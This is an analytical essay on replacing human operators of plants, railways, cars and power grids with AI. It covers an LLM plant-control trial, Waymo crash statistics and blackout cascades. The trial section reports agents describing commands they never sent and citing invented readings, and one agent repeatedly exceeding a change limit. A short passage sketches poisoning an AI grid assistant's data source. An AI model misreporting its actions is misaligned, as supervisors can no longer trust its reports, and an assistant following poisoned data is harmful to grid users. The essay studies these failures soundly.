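Unlike the ENEOS system, which learned a single task, a large language model can attempt many jobs from written instructions. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let two such models control real industrial equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries and cools air for a test chamber. It uses commercial machinery, and several research groups rely on it daily, but it is far less hazardous than a chemical plant.

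In each live run, an agent had to either raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a set band or warm the chamber by 0.6°C. It could change only one setting. Every command went through a safety layer, fixed code that the agent could not alter. The layer checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the value was within range, whether a person had recently adjusted the plant, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one.

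The agents reached the target band in 12 of 14 runs. In all eight dew-point runs, they reached it within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. The two failures were among the six temperature runs. Both started with the chamber warmer than usual after other people's experiments, so the target may have been unreachable, though in one of them the agent issued no command for three hours.

The safety layer refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Fifteen were for a setting that was off limits in that run, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The refusal rate of 41 per cent overstates how often the agents were wrong, because Joo and Kim had told them the goal but not which setting they could use, so they could find out only by being refused. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's guidance recommends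 adjusting, and a person with the same instructions might well have tried it too. One agent is harder to excuse because it kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit on total change, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

The agents' reports were a more serious problem. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported changes that it had not made. During one temperature run, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it noticed that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. With the open model GLM-5.2, 24 to 68 per cent of an agent's factual claims in a run had no support in what it had just read. The range was 4 to 19 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which checked the plant at every turn.

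A supervisor who relied on one of these reports could be worse off than the crew that misread the valve light at Three Mile Island, because the agent might not have sent any command. Joo and Kim therefore recommend treating the safety layer's log, rather than the agent's account, as the record of what happened. The supervisor would also need the plant's own readings, since a log of commands does not show whether a valve moved.

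Joo and Kim also replayed four real incidents at the plant to see whether agents would use the lessons that staff had written down. The agents used a lesson when it was in their instructions, but when it was only in the plant's searchable journal, they searched the journal in just 4 of 80 trials. Unless engineers include the relevant lessons in its instructions, an AI operator with access to every past report could therefore fail to learn from known problems, as staff did in the Idaho study of nuclear plants.

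### Purdue's reactor

The remote control of Purdue University's reactor in 2026 used machine learning only in its second stage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) says that the team first adjusted the power with a digital control loop, which is conventional automation. The team then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that ran inside software simulating the reactor. The laboratory does not say how many movements in the real reactor the model decided, or how long the model was in use.

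The automated system's task was to smooth out small fluctuations in the reactor's power by moving one auxiliary control rod, and the reactor's own safety systems could override any command. Computers in Idaho sent instructions to the reactor in Indiana over a network that also included a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Remote control adds a network link that can fail, which a crew in the building would not need.

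PUR-1 is also a very forgiving reactor. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a small reactor for teaching and research, with three control rods and cooling water that circulates without pumps. It produces at most about 10 kilowatts of heat. Just after a shutdown, radioactive decay would supply about 600 or 700 watts, compared with roughly 200 megawatts at Diablo Canyon. The test is a step towards AI that controls a reactor's power, but it could not show how an AI operator would handle the hours after an emergency shutdown, because PUR-1 would have so little decay heat to remove.

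### Washington's Metro, automatic and manual

Railways have much longer records. Washington's Metro is especially useful because it has gone from automatic to manual driving and back on the same tracks. The automatic system is conventional automation, in which equipment between the rails sends each train a speed and the train accelerates or brakes to match it. A driver has stayed in the cab throughout.

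Washington Metro trains ran automatically from the network's opening in 1976. On 22 June 2009, one of them hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people and injuring 80. Metro locates its trains with track circuits, which pass a signal through the rails and register a train when its wheels interrupt that signal. Technicians had replaced part of one circuit five days earlier, and the circuit had stopped detecting trains reliably. When a train stopped on that section of track, the control system treated the section as empty. According to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, the system was still commanding the second train to travel at 55 miles per hour when it hit the first. The driver braked when she saw the train ahead, but could not stop in time.

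The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the track circuit and Metro's failure to use a test that would have found the fault. *DC Metrorail gets approval to restore automated operation*, in *Trains*, says that the automatic driving system was not at fault. This is true of the equipment that drove the train, which followed its commands. But the track circuits both set the automatic train's speed and were supposed to prevent collisions, so one fault defeated both the operator and the protection. This is a case of b in the risk formula.

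Drivers can sometimes prevent a collision when track circuits fail, because they can see the train ahead. They had done so in 2005, when circuits failed in a tunnel near Rosslyn station and drivers saw the trains in front and braked in time. The driver at Fort Totten did not have enough distance to stop.

Another fatal collision, in January 1996, had more to do with automatic driving itself. During a snowstorm, an automatic train slid past the platform at Shady Grove and hit a parked train, killing the driver of the moving train. The automatic system had braked as though the rails had normal grip. Metro had by then stopped drivers from routinely switching to manual control, even in bad weather, so the driver did not have the discretion to go more slowly.

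Metro switched to manual driving after Fort Totten and kept it for fifteen and a half years. In that time it had no fatal collision between passenger trains, compared with two in the 33 years before. These numbers are too small to show that manual driving was safer. At the earlier rate, Metro would have expected about 0.9 such collisions in the manual period, and the chance of having none would have been about 39 per cent. Metro also repaired and tested its track circuits after 2009, which would have made either kind of driving safer. The one passenger death in a major accident during the manual years, in January 2015, came from smoke in a tunnel after an electrical fault and was unrelated to who was driving.

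Signal overruns are more common than collisions, so they should be more informative. During the manual period, drivers passed red signals often enough that the Federal Transit Administration investigated in 2016. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024 and to the whole network in June 2025. Metro's operator, WMATA, said that month that no train in automatic mode had passed a red signal since the restart. That record covers about six months, and only part of the network was automatic for most of that time.

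Station overruns got worse, however. Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024) reported that some trains went past their stopping points on the first day, in some cases by as little as a foot. An overrun of a foot is harmless, but a longer one can leave doors beyond the end of the platform. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) describes an unannounced visit to a drivers' class in February 2025 to check on measures that Metro had introduced to deal with an increase in station overruns in automatic mode. Neither WMATA nor the commission gave the number of overruns per train-kilometre in these statements, so the two periods cannot be properly compared.

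Such a comparison would also have to account for other changes. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) lists recent audits of the signals, the railcars and rail operations, all of which Metro was still responding to before the restart. In February 2024 the commission had also ordered better training for the staff who certify drivers. Trains now run faster, at up to 75 miles per hour on some stretches, which puts the automatic system at a disadvantage in the comparison. On the other hand, WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines* reports that drivers take over in bad weather, around track work and when trains in both directions share one track. This is sensible after Shady Grove, but it leaves the hardest driving to people, which alone could give automatic trains fewer overruns than manual ones.

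### Driverless metros and the Kuala Lumpur collision

Some metros have no driver on board. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983 and Vancouver followed a few years later. By 2018, the world had more than 1,000 kilometres of such lines. They too mostly use fixed rules rather than machine learning. Their record over four decades is good, but they have had major accidents. In Osaka in 1993, a driverless train failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, another set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers behind it, injuring at least 14. A broken wire had kept the motors from receiving the command to change direction, but the control system operated as if they had received it.

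In the worst recent collision on a driverless line, a person was driving one of the trains. On 24 May 2021, a train on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line could no longer run automatically because of a fault in its onboard computer. An employee boarded the empty train to move it but drove in the wrong direction, and it collided head-on in a tunnel with an automatic train carrying more than 200 passengers. More than 200 people were injured, dozens of them seriously. Malaysia's transport ministry blamed the employee.

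This collision counts against the driverless line, even though an employee was driving. He was driving only because the automation had failed, and staff on a driverless line rarely practise that job. Bainbridge's argument about operators who take over from automation applies here almost exactly. Railways with drivers also recover broken-down trains by hand, and any accidents that result should count against them in the same way.

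Driverless lines have safety advantages besides their control systems. Most are new, with modern signals and trains. They have no level crossings, and many have doors along the platform edge that keep people off the track. The same doors would make an old line with drivers safer. They also add a hazard. In January 2022, a passenger on Shanghai's driverless Line 15 died after the platform doors trapped her beside the train. To estimate how much of the difference in accidents per train-kilometre is due to the absence of a driver, researchers would therefore need to compare lines of similar age, with similar signalling and platform doors.

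### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software counts as an AI operator because it uses machine learning to interpret sensor data and choose how to drive. The cars carry passengers on public streets, and the company publishes its mileage, so its record is the best available evidence of what happens to accidents when AI replaces a human operator.

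By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas the company uses for its comparison: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the cars' crash rates with Waymo's estimates for human drivers. The ranges in the last column reflect chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not uncertainty in the human rates.

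| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |

The outcome in the first row is the closest to a major accident as defined here. The comparison rests on only about three Waymo crashes, against about 58 expected for human drivers. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare them separately.

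Waymo's crash figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the type in which its cars improved least on human drivers. Many of these were probably other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which Waymo's software can do little to prevent.

To estimate the human rates, Waymo takes crashes that police recorded in the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for a federal estimate that 32 per cent of them are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments for underreporting.

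#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison using an earlier and smaller record of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the reports that companies must file with the federal government, which include very minor events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. They removed duplicates and crashes that did not qualify. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22 per cent of them to the police.

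On this measure, the driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Smart Cities Dive gives the same figures. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, or roughly 60 to 76 per cent lower allowing only for chance variation in the count of 64. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. The researchers' judgements are subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one.

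The two studies' results differ for individual cities. Waymo finds its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90 per cent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction in all reportable crashes of only 35 per cent in San Francisco, compared with 76 per cent in Phoenix. In Austin it finds 4 per cent more crashes than for human drivers, though the cars had driven few miles there. The studies count different kinds of crash over different years, and IIHS does not adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that differences in what gets reported to the police may also explain some of the variation.

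Waymo reports similar rates of injury crashes for its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. The estimated rate for human drivers is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. This difference in the human estimates explains most of the gap between the two cities in how much lower Waymo's crash rate is, in percentage terms. The overall finding that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is much firmer than the percentage for any one city.

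#### What critics object to

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is unfair to compare new cars full of expensive sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old and have a distracted driver. They argue that much of the benefit could come from automatic emergency braking, which human drivers can have too. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this objection in 2024, using insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles. Waymo still had about 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars, many of which have such braking. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference, although Waymo also had a stake in that study.

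Differences in occupancy also bias the comparison. A car with a human driver always has at least one person inside. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo's cars often travel empty between passengers, so an identical crash may injure fewer people. Counting crashes in which an airbag deployed largely avoids this problem, because deployment depends mainly on the force of the impact. The reduction in those crashes is also 82 per cent, so empty cars can't explain much of the result.

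It is harder to rule out that Waymo's cars drove in easier conditions. The comparison covers only city streets. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's warnings that it hardly ever snows in these areas and that the figures are not adjusted for time of day. Time of day could bias the result either way, since taxis work late at night, when more of the other drivers are drunk.

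Philip Koopman, an expert on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can serve as publicity and make unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents seem less important. His objection also applies to infrastructure, where an unusual failure may be the one that kills people. However, counting every incident equally would overstate the risk. Infobae reports 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months of federal records. According to Waymo, about 41 per cent of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than one mile per hour.

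The most important objection for infrastructure is that the average driver is easy to outperform. IIHS president David Harkey said that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Licensed reactor operators have passed examinations, train regularly on a simulator, work under a supervisor and can check one another. Outperforming the average driver by 82 per cent does not show that AI would outperform them. A closer comparison would be with professional taxi drivers who are sober, alert and driving a new car.

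### Whether a reactor or a grid has the same advantages

A car or a train can usually stop when something goes wrong, which in most cases gives people time to work out what to do next. Similarly, the operators of the ENEOS column can switch off the AI or shut the column down. Stopping is not perfectly safe, though. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Many cars stopping at once can also cause trouble, as Waymo's did in a San Francisco power cut.

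A reactor has only part of this advantage, because its fuel still needs cooling after a shutdown. Some new designs are meant to cool themselves without pumps or operators. An AI operator at such a plant would have a fallback much closer to a car's safe stop, and its accident rate would depend as much on the reactor's design as on the software.

A power grid has no safe stopped state. Supply must match demand from second to second, and shutting the grid down causes the blackout its operators are trying to prevent. Automatic relays disconnect a line before it overheats, but the power then flows through other lines and may overload them. The protection system can therefore make the disturbance worse, which a train's emergency brake seldom does.

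Operators of automated cars and trains can also limit automation to easier conditions. Waymo chooses the cities and streets where its cars drive, and Washington's Metro gives its trains back to drivers in bad weather, but a grid operator has to work in all weather. An AI could run a reactor at steady power and return control to humans in an emergency, but only if the plant kept a crew. That crew would have spent most of its time watching, so it would face the same problem as the employee in Kuala Lumpur, with much less room for error.

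A reactor benefits more from closed surroundings than a grid does. A nuclear site keeps out the public much as a metro tunnel does, and most of its equipment is indoors. The sea, the weather and the outside power supply can still disturb it, as kelp did at Diablo Canyon and ice did at Wolf Creek. A grid's lines cross thousands of miles of open country, exposed to storms, trees and fires.

New equipment could help both human crews and AI operators. If a utility replaced its crew with AI and its ageing sensors with new ones at the same time, accidents might fall because of the sensors, and people would credit the AI. The utility could separate the two effects by giving the new sensors to the human crew first, at least at some plants, and recording how disturbances changed before it brought in the AI.

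These systems differ most in how quickly they build up operating experience. Many times a day, Waymo's software deals with junctions, cyclists and cars that brake suddenly, and human drivers fail in these situations often enough to give a reliable rate for comparison. The 94 American reactors add only 94 reactor-years of experience each year, nearly all of it uneventful. Power grids fall in between. Their operators correct small imbalances and voltage problems all day, so an AI operator could build up a large record on those tasks within months. But large blackouts are years apart, and they usually begin with a combination of faults unlike the problems operators correct every day.

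## Incident investigations and network models: how failures spread

Large blackouts are too rare to yield a useful accident rate, but investigators have reconstructed several almost second by second, showing how a small fault grows into a large one. This matters for comparing AI and human operators because an operator affects how far faults spread as well as how often they start. Only the last of the four incidents below involved machine learning in control. People and conventional automation ran the equipment in the other three, which help show which weaknesses an AI operator would remove and which it would inherit.

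### Ohio, August 2003: a silent alarm failure

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio left 50 million people without power across eight US states and part of Canada. Shepard (2003) reported in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* that the trouble followed the unexpected shutdown of the Eastlake power plant near Cleveland, which forced its owner, the utility FirstEnergy, to bring more power into the area over long-distance lines.

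At 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. The operators received no warning of this and took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines sagged into trees and switched off, although each was carrying less than its rated load. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines. The control room's screens still received measurements, but the operators relied on alarms to know where to look. A neighbouring utility and a nuclear plant phoned to report problems, but the operators did not act on the calls because their own system showed nothing wrong. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

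The regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided an independent check, using a program that estimated the state of the whole grid from incoming measurements. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that someone serviced the tool that updated the data every five minutes, then went to lunch without restoring it properly. Even after staff noticed the mistake, the program could not produce a valid result, because its model of the grid still included a line that had failed elsewhere in Ohio.

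At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected the line between the Sammis power plant and a substation called Star. The relay was meant to isolate short circuits, which show up as high current and low voltage. The overloaded line had both, but no short circuit. The relay's rule was sound but the measurements were misleading, much as the train at Fort Totten received a speed command based on a false reading. The overload then spread to lines in neighbouring states, and more than 500 generating units shut down within about eight minutes.

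The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout was preventable. According to BTW Media, the grid was still within its limits shortly before 15:05, about 50 minutes after the alarms failed, and the cascade became uncontrollable only after another hour. The Task Force found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have stopped the blackout, which disconnected about 61,800 megawatts. But FirstEnergy's operators saw no reason to cut off anyone because they "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition" of their system (Task Force, quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*).

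The blackout was a major accident, though at first it only interrupted service. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

An AI operator would probably have noticed the first lost line, because the measurements were still arriving and it could have read them all directly without waiting for an alarm. It would have lost that advantage if its engineers had instead connected it to the alarm list or to the Midwest ISO's faulty estimate. Somebody would still have had to cut off customers in Cleveland to protect people in New York, and an AI operator trained mainly to avoid outages might have delayed that decision as long as a cautious manager would.

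NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, objects in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to treating the alarm software or a tree as the cause. It holds responsible the people and organisations whose decisions let such faults develop, including those who should have kept branches away from the lines. Replacing the control room crew would have changed only some of those decisions, and the trees would still have been near the lines.

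### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: protection that spread the fault

The alarm failure in Ohio left operators more than an hour and a half to act, but the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds on 28 April 2025. In its final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, a 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes. The main one was voltage that rose too fast for anyone to control.

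Voltage on a grid depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power flow in an alternating-current system that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had oscillated twice, with power swinging between regions. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage went up. It was still within the permitted range at 12:32.

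Large wind and solar plants then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was, so when they produced less they also absorbed less. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
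| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions lose another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants and caused more of them to disconnect. The equipment that disconnected each plant was there to protect it from damage, so the cascade consisted largely of protection systems working as intended. In the risk formula for a single plant, protection can only help once the operator has failed, but on this grid, protecting one plant raised the voltage at the others.

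The panel found that high-voltage protection at some plants was set below the limits in the rules, so those plants disconnected too early. Even correct settings left little room for error, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same voltage. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, states that voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for 16 seconds. Under ENTSO-E's incident classification scale, high voltage is a violation only if it lasts for more than 30 seconds.

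The grid's last defence, which automatically cuts off customers, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it for a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. The problem this time was high voltage, and lightening the load on the lines by cutting off customers does not lower it.

Spain's operators could not act fast enough either. They had to manually connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) shows that only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the coils minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pushed the voltage down.

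More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout, including those of three members of a family poisoned by generator fumes.

A faster operator could have connected the remaining coils in time, so this is the clearest of the four cases for replacing people. But the panel recommends switching the coils automatically, which a fixed rule could do without AI. Its other main remedy is to make wind and solar plants respond to the voltage directly. An AI operator would also have lacked some of the information the crew lacked, because neither the transmission companies nor the local networks could see most of the small rooftop solar systems that disconnected as the voltage rose.

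### Virginia, July 2026: many sites with the same response

On 22 July 2026, a transmission line developed a fault in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. The grid's protection isolated it correctly. The local utility, Dominion Energy, said that the data centres' own controls then disconnected them from the grid and started their backup power (Shafaqna, *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers*, 2026). Demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts within seconds, roughly the output of three or four large reactors. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, called it the largest event of its kind in PJM's history (Howland, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, 2026).

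Morning Energy's *Load at Play* (2026) describes the event as "a generator outage in reverse". When demand disappears, power stations are suddenly producing too much, and frequency and voltage rise. The voltage disturbance was noticeable as far away as Chicago. PJM's operators kept the grid stable, and the demand returned once conditions were normal. This was neither a blackout nor a major accident, although the voltage rose, as it had in Spain.

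Each data centre's decision was reasonable, because computers tolerate voltage dips badly and a site with its own batteries and generators loses little by using them. The danger came from so many sites doing this at once. NERC had studied a smaller case in the same area in July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand disappeared. A faulty line had automatically switched back on several times, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many of the data centres had backup systems that counted the dips and disconnected from the grid after the third one within a minute. No site's owner could have seen the danger by examining that rule, because it was dangerous only when many neighbouring sites used it too.

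PJM and Dominion were still reviewing the 2026 event in August, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026), and PJM was considering "ride-through" standards that would require large customers to stay connected during brief disturbances. These standards would apply to the whole group because nothing had gone wrong at any individual site. If AI operators with the same training ran many facilities on one grid, they could create the same problem with less warning, because engineers would find no three-dip rule in their settings.

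### San Francisco, December 2025: a queue for human help

The first fault was a fire on 20 December 2025 at a substation owned by the utility PG&E. KTVU's *PG&E* reports that investigators traced it to moisture and contamination on an insulating board, which let current flow where it shouldn't. About 130,000 customers, a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, lost power, and traffic lights went dark.

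Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company adopted these checks out of caution when its service was young. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. During the larger one on 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.

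Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to California's regulator. The first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had few problems for several hours. Requests rose sharply at around 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, though not always at dark junctions. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) stated that more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

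The fallback was a small staff. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for all of Waymo's cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If each request took 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 people could answer 140 requests a minute. At 100 requests a minute, there would be hardly any wait. At 200, the queue would grow by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes. Doubling the requests therefore far more than doubles the wait once requests exceed what the staff can handle. Waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which can cause other cars to request help.

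A second fallback, Waymo's hotline for first responders, failed in the same way. Emergency staff called it 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive about a taxi that was blocking a fire engine. The SFCTA says that stalled taxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire, which had caused the power cut that stalled the taxis.

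In these accounts, officials did not attribute any deaths to the delays, so the incident was a disruption that could have become a major accident. The substation's failure and the dark traffic lights would have caused congestion whoever was driving. But human drivers at a dark junction do not have to wait for help from a colleague in another state. They may drive through it badly, and some will crash, but one driver's hesitation does not leave hundreds of others without help.

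Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the company had mismanaged its operations. Experts disagree about the remedy. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says regulators should require backup remote assistance for catastrophic failures (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told CBS News that the cars would do better with less human involvement. Waymo has moved partly in his direction and now marks areas without power so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there. An alert also warns staff when requests surge.

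A company that supervised AI operators at many plants from one centre would face the same choice. Ten supervisors could usually handle isolated faults at 50 plants without delay, but a storm that disturbed all 50 at once would leave 40 without a supervisor, when conditions were furthest from the AI's training data. The company could hire more supervisors, but they would be idle on almost all other days. Letting the AI act without confirmation would avoid the queue but remove the human check when the AI is most likely to need it.

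### The branching model

A simple model shows why modest changes in how faults spread can matter so much. Suppose that each failure directly causes r further failures on average. One initial failure then causes r others, those cause r² more, and so on. When r is below 1, the average total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, one failure leads to two in total, counting the first. With r at 0.9, it leads to ten, and raising r to 0.95 doubles that to 20. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can keep growing until every component has failed. Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and other researchers have used models of this kind to study blackouts.

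Cascades vary widely around their average size. If the number of failures that each one causes varies randomly around r (in a Poisson distribution), then with r at 0.9 about 41 per cent of initial failures cause no others, and just under 2 per cent grow to 100 failures or more. With r at 0.5, a cascade of that size practically never happens. A grid with an r of 0.9 could therefore run for a long time with mostly small disturbances, and its operators might not notice how close it was to a large one.

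The model also shows how an AI operator could reduce initial failures and still increase the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that human crews allow ten initial failures a year and r is 0.5, giving 20 failures in total. An AI operator halves the initial failures to five, but r rises to 0.9 because every site responds to a disturbance in the same way, and the total rises to 50. The AI could just as well reduce the total. If it allowed as many initial failures as the crews but disconnected overloaded equipment early enough to cut r from 0.5 to 0.2, the total would fall from 20 to 12.5. Tests at a single plant could measure the initial failures but not r.

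In real cascades, r changes over time. In Ohio, failures followed one another slowly for an hour, with about 27 minutes between the first two lost lines. After the Sammis–Star line failed, each loss caused several more within seconds. The value of r rose as the grid lost its spare capacity, so an estimate from small everyday disturbances would have been too low for the last few minutes. The model also treats each failure as a separate cause, so it does not represent data centres that all disconnect because of the same voltage dip.

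### Networks that depend on each other

The branching model does not include a map of the network, so it cannot show how a failure in one kind of infrastructure causes another kind to fail. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010). Their example was the September 2003 blackout in Italy, in which power station shutdowns cut off electricity to communication equipment, and the loss of communications then affected more power stations.

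One model of how failures spread links two networks of equal size, such as power stations and communication centres. Each point is paired with one in the other network and fails if its partner fails. A point also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. The researchers removed some points from the first network at random, then worked out which points in the second would fail as a result, which further points in the first would then fail, and so on until no more failed.

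A randomly linked network with an average of k links per point keeps a connected main body as long as more than 1/k of its points survive the initial removal. Two interdependent networks of this kind need about 2.46/k to survive. With an average of four links per point, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its points at random before the main body breaks up, while the interdependent pair can lose only about 39 per cent.

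A single network shrinks gradually as it loses points, but the interdependent pair collapses suddenly. In the pair with four links per point, about 31 per cent of points still work just before the threshold, and practically none work just after it. Someone watching the pair deteriorate would see little warning of the collapse.

The model assumes that a power station stops the moment it loses its data link, which real stations do not do, and it leaves out the batteries that communication centres usually have. It also leaves out the physics of power flow, which can cause an overload far from the original failure. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) compared the model with simulations that included power flows. Closer links between the power and communication networks made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications to limit the damage. The only exception was the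 most extreme case, in which any communication failure immediately caused a power failure.

Whether a link helps or harms therefore depends on what happens when it breaks. An AI operator in a distant computing centre would need power and communications to control the grid, and both depend on the grid. If local controls held the equipment steady after losing contact, the link would mostly help. But if the equipment shut down or kept following the last command, the arrangement would be much closer to Buldyrev's model.

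Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK* that AI can connect infrastructures through shared models, data sources and update channels. These links do not appear on maps of cables and pipes. In one hypothetical scenario, an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a hurried operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the same wrong information. Two utilities with no physical connection could both suffer from such an attack if they bought the assistant from the same supplier.

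### Fifty plants with the same software

Suppose that 50 plants each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.01, or 0.5 a year. This is true whether the plants fail independently or always fail together, but the two cases look very different:

| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
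| Chance that at least one plant fails in a year | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more fail in a year | 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 fail in a year | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1% |

The accident rate per plant-year is identical, but the harm probably differs, so a comparison based only on that rate would miss the difference. When one power station fails, others make up the shortage, and neighbouring plants can send spare parts and staff, but this is impossible if all 50 fail at once. However, fully shared failures would leave 99 years in 100 without any accident.

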